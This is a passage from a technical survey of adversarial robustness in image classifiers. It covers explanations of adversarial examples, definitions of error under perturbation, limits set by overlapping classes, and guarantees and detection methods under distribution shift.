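| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, most of the smallest successful perturbations that a standard search finds are bugs, but almost none of those it finds at a radius of 8/255 are. These shares don't measure how common bugs are among all the successful perturbations that exist. For nearly every image, Nakkiran's search found a perturbation at the same radius that hardly ever transferred.

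Random changes to the image also distinguish the two types of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept theirs only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to also affect the other networks was 0.38 for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 for adversarial training. Most of these networks' vulnerability at 3/255 and above would therefore remain if the bugs disappeared.

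Crawford and colleagues also repeated the robustified-image experiment. At 3/255, the network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Filtering the images helped, but few of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, so the network still seems to have learned non-robust features from data that should not have contained any.

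### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how the network represents concepts internally. A hidden layer with m units outputs m numbers, which define a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and they call the concept a feature. (This is a narrower sense than that of Ilyas and colleagues, for whom any function of the input is a feature.) A layer can represent more than m features only if some of their directions are not perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks and suggested a link with adversarial examples.

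Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features by unit vectors at 120° to each other. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read the strength of feature 1, the next layer projects this sum onto v₁. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so the reading is

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

Moving one unit along v₁ therefore raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the readings of the other two features by 0.5 each. An attacker can lower feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.5 without changing feature 1 itself, by raising each of the other two features by 0.5.

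This interference could cause errors in a unit that responds only when its reading is above some threshold, but not in a classifier that picks the largest reading. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength, so the strongest feature always has the largest reading.

Crowding more features into the plane does cause errors. Suppose seven features are placed at equal angles, and an input has feature 1 at strength 1 and the others at 0. If the correct label is the strongest feature, a perturbation needs an ℓ2 norm of 0.71 to change it, but a norm of 0.23 is enough to give a neighbouring feature the largest reading. About 89% of the smaller perturbation's squared norm falls on the five features that belong to neither of the two classes involved, which may be why such perturbations look meaningless.

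In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks on a similar task, where they could recompute the correct label after every perturbation. Their formula for the best attack from class j to class k changes each input value in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j, where w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions give about 0. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores. More informatively, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements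 of features became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to image classifiers to force the classes to share dimensions, and reported that successful attacks had the predicted structure. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Classes often share some dimensions in ordinary networks too. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions.

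Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to establish a causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Making each feature rarer in the data led the networks to represent more features, and a perturbation of fixed relative size then caused larger reconstruction errors, although vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and, in one comparison, roughly halved the average overlap between features.

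These are real interventions, but they don't change superposition alone. Making features rarer also changes the data, and adversarial training has other effects. The small networks reconstruct their inputs instead of labelling them, so their errors are not changes of class.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet-18 or measure it directly. As a proxy, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the hidden layers' outputs from a few features at a time. Its reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. This is evidence that training for robustness reduces superposition, but it doesn't show that reducing superposition makes an image classifier robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fragility of real networks superposition causes.

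### Using only a small part of the difference

*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier. In its simplest case, each of d classes has one example in d dimensions, and every coordinate is a standard Gaussian variable. The examples are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that assigns the class of the nearest example withstands perturbations of up to about √(d/2), or 39 for d = 3,072.

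They then take a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and exactly 0 for all the others:

1. Each class's weights must be perpendicular to the examples of the other d − 1 classes, which leaves only one possible direction.
2. An example has length √d, about 55, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1, however large d is.
3. The class score depends on nothing else, so an attacker needs to change only this small component. A perturbation with a typical size of 2 is enough to swap the scores of two classes.

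Gao and colleagues describe "feature compression", in which a network reduces a whole example to one small component. As a result, the network's robustness is only about 1/√d of the best possible.

The result depends on requiring the outputs to be exactly 1 and 0. If we instead use each class's own example as its weights, the classifier is still linear and labels every example correctly with high probability, but it withstands perturbations of about 38 in the case above. So neither the data nor linearity makes the network fragile here. Gao and colleagues defend the requirement partly by pointing to trained networks. In a related two-class problem with 12 dimensions, 18 of the 20 linear networks that fitted all the data had weights close to the predicted direction. They calculate that those 18 averaged 0.36 of the best possible robustness, close to the predicted 0.33.

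For deep networks, Gao and colleagues consider the straight path from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the path makes an angle θ with the gradient of the score gap, the gap changes only cos θ times as fast as it would along the gradient. An attack along the gradient therefore needs to cover only a fraction of the distance, as long as the gradient's length stays about the same. They tested this on four ImageNet photographs of spaniels, each paired with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. They predicted attack lengths of 3.5% to 8.1% of half the distance between the photographs, and the attacks they found measured 6.1% to 8.3%.

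Four pairs is a very small sample. The formula also holds for any score whose gradient keeps roughly the same length. A small cosine describes how a network is fragile, but it doesn't explain why training produced that gradient, so "root cause" in the paper's title is an overstatement.

### Which experiments could decide between them?

Retraining on relabelled images distinguishes shared patterns from quirks of a single network and shows that both occur, but it does not distinguish non-robust features from superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations which exploit interference combine features that are useful in their own right, so a new network could learn from these perturbations too. Crawford and colleagues' measure has the same limitation because it detects weaknesses that several networks share, and these could come from a shared arrangement of features as well as from a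 pattern in the data.

A better test would keep the data fixed and give the network more dimensions for the same features. If interference between features is the main cause of fragility, robustness should improve. If the network relies on a faint but useful pattern, there is no reason to expect extra dimensions to help. The evidence that robustness improves comes mostly from small artificial networks. Von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had larger margins on CIFAR-10, up to a point, but widening a network changes much more than the overlap between its features.

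Neither explanation is necessary for fragility, because networks are also fragile on Nakkiran's black and white images, which contain no faint cue and only one feature to represent. On photographs, several explanations can be true of the same perturbation. A faint texture may be more common in cats than in dogs, its direction in a hidden layer may overlap with those of other features, and the resulting gradient may be nearly perpendicular to the difference between a particular dog and the nearest cat.

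The explanations do imply different remedies. Ilyas and colleagues would discourage networks from using non-robust features. Gao and colleagues argue that such a feature may be a fragment of a robust one, so a robust classifier should keep it and also use the rest of the robust feature. The success of adversarial training doesn't show which remedy is right, because it makes the features that networks share harder to change and also appears to reduce superposition.

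## When should a small change of input change the label?

The proposed remedies for fragility all make predictions respond less to small changes in the input. This helps only when the correct label stays the same. If someone redraws part of a handwritten 3 so that it becomes a 5, the predicted label should change too.

### Three definitions of an error

Suppose an attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers compare the prediction for x′ with three different things:

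- **Prediction change:** the prediction for x′ differs from the prediction for x.
- **Corrupted instance:** the prediction for x′ differs from the correct label of x.
- **Error region:** the prediction for x′ differs from the correct label of x′.

The definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. Otherwise they can conflict. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. The table applies the three definitions to this pair of images.

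| Predictions for the original and the altered image | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | error | error | no error |
| 3, then 3 | no error | no error | error |
| 5, then 5 | no error | error | no error |
| 3, then 8 | error | error | error |

A perfect classifier produces the first row, so its correct answer counts as an error under two of the three definitions. Robust accuracy follows the corrupted-instance definition, because a prediction is both correct and stable exactly when every nearby input gets the original input's correct label. This is why, in the example on a line, a constant classifier could have higher robust accuracy than the true rule.

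Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, under which a perfect classifier makes no errors at any radius. Using this definition requires knowing the correct label of the altered input. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already included this requirement in their definition of an adversarial example. They call the source of correct labels an "oracle". For a malicious PDF file, the oracle can be a virtual machine that opens the altered file and checks whether it still does harm.

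The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different distances to an error. Suppose inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1. A classifier has learned to require those four and 96 others, so it almost always answers 0 and is right about 94% of the time. Under the prediction-change definition, the average distance is about 50 flips, because changing the classifier's answer to 1 requires turning every zero among its 100 bits into a one. Under the error-region definition, the average is about two flips, because setting the four relevant bits to 1 changes the correct label while the classifier still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for two different rules of this kind, the error-region distance is at most one flip more than the number of bits in the shorter rule.

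### Changes that the network ignores

In the example with bits, the classifier's error is to keep its prediction when it should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study this failure in image classifiers. They built an invertible network, whose full output contains enough information to reconstruct the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They then made new images as follows:

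1. Run two images of different classes through the network.
2. Combine the class scores of the first image with the ignored numbers of the second.
3. Run the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination.

The new image looked like the second image, but the invertible network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. A gradient search produced nearly the same result in ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the invertible design was not the cause.

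Any classifier that reduces an image to a thousand scores must lose some information. Surprisingly, these scores leave out most of what people use to recognise the object. But the experiment didn't limit the size of the change, so it doesn't show that the network ignores small changes that should change the label.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using further clues once one clue predicts the label. To test this, they added a single pixel, whose position revealed the class, to each MNIST training digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images but mislabelled 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. They also tried a loss that penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the class from the ignored numbers. This loss reduced the invertible network's error rate on the same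 test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

### What people saw within a certified radius

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small alterations that change an image's correct label. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes, found the one closest to the test digit, and altered the digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty raters then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. All of them agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

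| Limit on the change | Successful, made by program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

In a separate test that instead limited the number of changed pixels, 55% of the program's alterations succeeded, and the successful ones changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Networks trained to be robust did worse on the successful images than an ordinary network. At radius 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of them, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had reported the same kind of conflict.

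They also tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images the program had altered within this radius, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the raters' labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the raters on 12%, about what guessing would give. The certificates were mathematically valid, but many covered images that people no longer saw as the original digit.

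This is consistent with the measured separation of real classes. MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, but that measurement covers only images in the dataset, and a 3 altered to look like a 5 need not be close to any 5 in it. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited supply of such digits might never include the altered ones. A network can therefore be wrong about all the altered digits without losing any accuracy on the test set.

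They describe a simple problem in which this happens. The correct label depends only on one feature, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, is nearly unrelated to the label in general but agrees with it 99% of the time in a tidied dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 99% on the dataset, even if every feature can change by 0.99. However, changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the correct label without changing the prediction. The second feature is the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found, because it is very stable but has little to do with the label's meaning. The number of bright pixels in a digit may be a real example, since it helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to change within radius 0.4.

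Randomly changing the misleading feature during training would make it useless as a cue. Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training on digits with random rotations and shifts. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but at large radii they still agreed less often than the ordinary network.

The human study covers only one simple dataset. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Some defences have aimed to withstand changes as large as 32/255. Even at the usual radius of 8/255, some attacked images fool people.

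### When the classes overlap

So far we have assumed that every input has one correct label. But some photographs don't contain enough information to determine the label. For example, a dog photographed from behind may look like a cat. Even the best possible classifier therefore makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error.

In a simple example, two equally likely classes on a line have Gaussian distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0. An input from the class with mean +1 is positive with probability 84.1%, and by symmetry this is also the classifier's overall accuracy.

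At radius 0.5, an input from the upper class counts towards robust accuracy only if it is above 0.5, which has a probability of 69.1%. No other classifier can do better, because an attacker can subtract 0.5 from every input of the upper class and add 0.5 to every input of the lower one. The classes are then centred at 0.5 and −0.5, and no classifier can classify them with more than 69.1% accuracy. At radius 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical by shifting each by 1. The best robust accuracy is then 50%, which a constant classifier achieves.

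In this example the error-region definition no longer makes sense for single inputs, because every input could belong to either class. If we require the prediction to match every label that could occur near an input, no prediction passes. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, found this effect on an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents. A network's score fell from 84.24% under the usual definition to almost zero when they also checked the labels of neighbouring points.

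Zhang and Sun try to calculate how much overlapping classes limit certified robust accuracy. They model the stability requirement as a blur that spreads each input's label evenly over the ball around it. This blurring never lowers the Bayes error. To estimate the highest possible certified robust accuracy, they exclude every input within the ball's radius of the boundary between the blurred classes, then subtract the errors among the remaining inputs. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their estimate is 67.49%, while the best certified robust accuracy they cite is 62.84%. They conclude that Bayes errors partly explain the limited progress in certified training.

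The formula that gives 67.49% measures accuracy on blurred inputs rather than robust accuracy on the original ones, so 67.49% is not a proven upper bound on robust accuracy. For the two Gaussian classes, the same formula gives 68.4% at radius 0.5, but the boundary at 0 achieves a robust accuracy of 69.1%.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of how images are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image. Training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so the overlap between classes must come from these bumps, since blurring the images by 2/255, or about 0.008, would not make them overlap. Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so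 this result doesn't disprove the CIFAR-10 figure, but it suggests that the figure is too low.

Some overlap between photographs is still likely. Zhang and Sun cite a study in which more than a third of the relabelled CIFAR-10 images had no single agreed label, though a few careless answers could account for part of this disagreement. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) between 3.1% and 5.2%. These are far below the loss of about a third that their estimate implies for CIFAR-10.

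Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement that lets a small share of the perturbations within the radius change the prediction. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that overlap limits this property too, but only as much as it would limit full robustness at a much smaller radius. For example, suppose 10% of the perturbations between −0.5 and 0.5 may change the prediction for an input on the line. Inputs then need to be only 0.4 from the boundary, and the score rises from 69.1% to 72.6%. In many dimensions the gain can be far larger, because random perturbations rarely move an input towards the boundary. For the same reason, this requirement gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the direction.

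### Choosing a radius

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that if it is wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Certifying correctness would require the correct label at the time of prediction, and they see no current method that comes close to providing it.

Even a correct prediction can have a certificate that is too large. Suppose the correct label on a line changes from "low" to "high" at 0.5, and a classifier correctly labels 0.4 "low" with a certified radius of 0.2. The certificate then proves that the classifier mislabels every input between 0.5 and 0.6. In general, if the correct label changes within the certified radius, the classifier must mislabel at least one input there.

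The ideal radius for an input would therefore be just below the distance to the nearest input with a different correct label. This distance varies from image to image, and people have to judge it. If people relabel even one altered image within the radius, the radius is too large for that input. Failing to find such an image is only weak evidence that the radius is small enough, because the search may have missed one. At radius 0.4, a program by Tramèr and colleagues changed people's labels for only 37% of the digits, while a person using an image editor changed them for 88%.

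The distance between classes in a dataset is only a rough guide to how large a change should preserve the label. Half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is about 0.37, yet people saw new digits at radius 0.3. In the ℓ∞ norm, a change of radius 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on images of more than one class.

A radius small enough to exclude every change that should alter the label also excludes many harmless changes. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. No single ℓ2 radius can include the noise and exclude the pineapple. A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be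 closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label, so giving each image the label of its nearest labeled example would solve the classification task.

### Refusing to answer

Turnbull and Čevora argue that calibrated confidence is what matters near a boundary, meaning that the classifier is certain only when the answer is certain. A classifier can use such confidence by refusing to answer when it is low. In the Gaussian example, suppose the classifier refuses whenever the input is within 0.5 of the boundary, which is how far the attack in the table moves every input towards the other class.

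| | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, no attack | 84.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Always answers, under attack | 69.1% | 0% | 30.9% |
| May refuse, no attack | 69.1% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
| May refuse, under attack | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% |

Refusing roughly halves the share of wrong answers under attack, but it also lowers the share of correct answers from 69.1% to 50%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does. A refusal may do little harm if a person can examine the doubtful cases, but an attacker who wants to overload that person can cause refusals.

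The classifier in this example uses the true location of the overlap between classes. With a trained network, we can measure only how close an input is to the network's own decision boundary, which may be far from the true one. For example, Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images of different objects to which a network gave exactly the same probabilities. A rule based on those probabilities would either leave all of the images unlabeled or give them all the same label.

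## What can be promised about labels away from the training distribution?

Every guarantee so far covers either new inputs from the training distribution or inputs within a small radius of them. In use, inputs often come from a different distribution. For example, a hospital may buy a classifier trained on another hospital's patients, or replace its scanner. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites several studies in which disease-detection systems generalised poorly, often because of such a shift.

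### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct label changes from "low" to "high" at 0.5, and the inputs in use lie between 1 and 2. The true label function might give "high" to everything above 0.5, or it might change back to "low" above 1. These two functions agree on every training input, so no amount of training data can show which is correct. A classifier that errs on 10% of the inputs between 1 and 2 under one function errs on 90% of them under the other, and any classifier's error on these inputs averages 50% over the two functions.

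The no-free-lunch theorem extends this argument to all label functions. If there are finitely many possible inputs and two labels, and a learner sees the correct labels of some of the inputs, then its expected error on the remaining inputs, averaged over all label functions, is exactly 1/2. The proof pairs up the label functions that differ only on a given unseen input. The learner sees the same training data under both functions in a pair, so it responds in the same way, and each possible answer is right for exactly one of them.

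A common textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem covers new inputs from the training distribution itself. Suppose a learner sees n examples drawn uniformly from 2n inputs with binary labels. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average over all possible labelings, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 for at least one labeling. For that labeling, the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though a perfect classifier exists.

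The average in the theorem gives equal weight to every label function. Nearly all of these functions assign labels as if by coin flips, so the labels of similar inputs are unrelated. The labels of similar photographs are related, so the theorem doesn't show that image classifiers must fail on new data. But any guarantee about unseen inputs requires an assumption that excludes most label functions or limits how the inputs can change.

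### How much error a shift can add

In the theory of distribution shift, the training distribution is the source and the distribution met in use is the target. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues bounded the target error of any classifier h from a given class, such as all networks of one design:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Here λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The divergence d compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Half of it is the largest difference between these two frequencies for any pair of classifiers in the class. The proof takes four steps:

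1. Let h* be the classifier whose two errors add up to λ.
2. On target inputs, h is wrong only if h* is wrong or h disagrees with h*.
3. The two classifiers disagree on target inputs at most ½d more often than on source inputs.
4. On source inputs, they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these frequencies gives the bound.

We can estimate the source error from labelled source examples and the divergence from unlabelled source and target inputs. Estimating λ requires target labels, which we don't have.

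A small example shows that the training data contain no information about λ. Let the possible inputs be 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, with the 500 even multiples of 0.001 as the source and the 500 odd ones as the target. The class consists of thresholds, each of which labels inputs "high" above some value. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of even and odd multiples in an interval differ by at most one, so ½d is at most 1/500, or 0.002. If the correct label changes only at 0.5, λ is 0 and the bound is excellent. If the labels of all the odd multiples are then reversed, the learner still sees the same data, but λ is at least 0.998 and the threshold at 0.5 mislabels every target input.

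A small λ isn't enough by itself either. For example, suppose all source inputs lie below 0.4 and are labeled "low", while all target inputs lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The true threshold could be 0.5, which makes every target input "high", or 0.9, which makes them all "low". In both cases λ is 0 but ½d is 1, and no learner can exceed 50% accuracy on the target inputs, averaged over the two cases.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved general versions of both failures, also in 2010. Neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own, even if every input has the same correct label in training and in use.

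The divergence is also a problem for deep networks. A class of large networks usually contains some that can tell source photographs from target photographs, for instance by the camera that took them. Two networks can then agree on the source and disagree on the target, so ½d is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful limit on the target error.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the bound but cannot remove λ. He trains h so that, for every f in the class, h and f disagree on target inputs at most slightly more often than f errs on source examples. Both rates can be measured without target labels. Since the condition holds for h*, whose source and target errors sum to λ, the target error of h is at most about λ. The usual method, which minimizes source error and then checks the divergence, guarantees only λ plus the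 lowest source error in the class. If there is no shift and the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs, λ is 10%, so the usual guarantee is 15% and the new one is 10%.

### When only the frequencies change

A much simpler guarantee is available if each input keeps its correct label and no input becomes too much more common. Let B be the largest ratio between an input's probability density under the target and under the source. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong can then become at most B times as common, so

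target error ≤ B × source error.

If the source error is 1% and no input's target-to-source probability ratio exceeds 10, the target error is at most 10%. It reaches 10% if every misclassified input became ten times as common. If the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the ratio is unbounded and we get no guarantee.

An attack that makes a classifier wrong on every input is an extreme case of such a shift. It moves all the probability onto misclassified inputs, so if these made up 1% of source inputs, the ratio must be at least 100. Gilmer and colleagues' network erred so rarely on the inner sphere that an attack there would need a ratio of more than 3 million.

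Ratios also multiply across dimensions. If the 3,072 values of an image were independent and each had a ratio of at most 1.01, the ratio for whole images could reach about 2 × 10¹³. A modest change to every pixel can therefore make the guarantee useless, but the guarantee may still be useful when the shift affects only a few quantities, such as the share of patients in each age group.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

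If we cannot promise correct labels for unfamiliar inputs, we might still try to detect those inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues study detectors that learn only from familiar examples in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable for a family of problems if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible within its class of detectors, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

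Detection is not learnable if the family includes every possible distribution of unfamiliar inputs, because some of these overlap with the familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones are uniform between 0.8 and 1.8. A detector should accept everything between 0.8 and 1 if unfamiliar inputs are rare, but reject everything there if they make up 90% of all inputs. The training examples contain no information about how common unfamiliar inputs will be. A detector that learns to accept all familiar inputs has an error of 18% when 90% of inputs are unfamiliar, while the best possible error is 2%.

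Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable with a fully connected ReLU network of suitable size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With infinitely many inputs, a network of fixed size cannot separate every arrangement of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and the best compromise again depends on how common the unfamiliar ones are.

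Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition, but this is of little practical use. There are about 10^7,398 possible 32 × 32 colour images. Fang and colleagues show that with one familiar class, the detector's class of functions must include almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, which is more than any real network could represent.

Detection is more promising if unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. In a closed and bounded input space, a detector that rejects any input too far from its nearest training examples then succeeds with enough data, provided the familiar classes are learnable. Handwritten digits and photographs of textures may be separated in this way. Fang and colleagues warn that more similar collections, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, may have overlapping distributions.

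The distance condition also excludes most adversarial examples. For example, an attack at the usual CIFAR-10 radius leaves the altered image very close to a familiar one. Even for inputs far from the familiar ones, "enough data" can mean enough examples to cover the familiar inputs, which is rarely feasible in high dimensions.

### Confidence far from the data

A detector that used the network's own confidence would need less computation. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The largest probability is the confidence, and we could reject any input for which it is low.

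*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so a straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the gap between any two scores grows linearly with distance, unless the two scores have the same slope. With two classes and a gap of 0.1 times the distance, the confidence is 73% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 100.

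Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays this. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate that condition in all the outer regions.

The problem comes from the shape of the score function, and other classifiers avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every score is close to 0, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

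The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues still found that networks were very confident on some images far from the training data. They therefore trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images. When they used only the noise images themselves, the networks remained overconfident on nearby images. They got much better results by searching around each noise image for the input on which the network was most confident and training on that, just as adversarial training searches for the input with the worst loss. In experiments, this also reduced confidence on images from unrelated datasets, but it isn't guaranteed to.

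Another common approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) examine four measures of uncertainty: the largest probability, the variance of the networks' probabilities, the entropy of their average (how evenly it is spread over the classes), and the mutual information, which is the part of that entropy due to disagreement. They show that as a single input feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, increases without limit, every measure converges to a fixed value, provided each network's scores respond to every feature in the outermost region.

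Uncertainty therefore stops increasing with distance, but it doesn't have to end up low. If all five networks in a group converge to 100% probability for the same class, the measures show no uncertainty. If three converge on one class and two on another, the average is 60% to 40%, and the measures still show uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that a diverse group could succeed this way. In their plots for two artificial crescent-shaped classes, ordinary groups of networks showed large open regions of constant uncertainty, while a group trained to be more diverse showed them less clearly. So a group of networks can detect unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

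### Permission to refuse

These detectors learn from familiar inputs alone. In practice, we often have a batch of unlabelled target inputs as well, such as the new hospital's scans. Goldwasser and colleagues used this in 2020 to define selective learning, also called PQ learning after the names of the two distributions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe the definition. From labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, the learner produces a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs to answer. With high probability, both of these must hold:

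- At most a share ε of target inputs get an answer that is wrong.
- The selector refuses at most a share ε of source inputs.

The guarantee holds however large the shift is. In the example with source inputs below 0.4 and target inputs between 0.6 and 0.8, the learner can refuse everything above 0.4. It then makes no errors whether the true threshold is 0.5 or 0.9, and it refuses no source inputs. It does refuse every target input, which the definition allows. But if the density ratio is at most B, the selector refuses at most a fraction Bε of the target inputs, so it cannot refuse many of them when the shift is mild.

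Selective learning avoids the impossibility theorems by assuming that a single rule from a known class gives the correct labels on both distributions. In the example with even and odd multiples of 0.001, a learner that assumes a threshold finds that all thresholds fitting the even multiples agree on nearly all the odd ones, so it labels those rather than refusing. If the labels of the odd multiples are reversed, every label it gives them is wrong. A learner that allowed for every possible label function would have to refuse every unseen input. The class must therefore contain the correct rule but be small enough for the examples to determine most labels.

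*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a version in which we can choose the balance between errors and refusals through a parameter R. Its selector refuses at most about 1/R of source inputs. If one rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, the share of target inputs with wrong answers is at most R times the source error, plus a small allowance. With a source error of 1% and R = 10, this gives at most about 10% wrong answers on the target and at most about 10% refusals on the source. This error bound matches the guarantee for a density ratio of at most 10, but here the shift can be arbitrary because the selector filters the inputs.

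### Rejecting the whole batch

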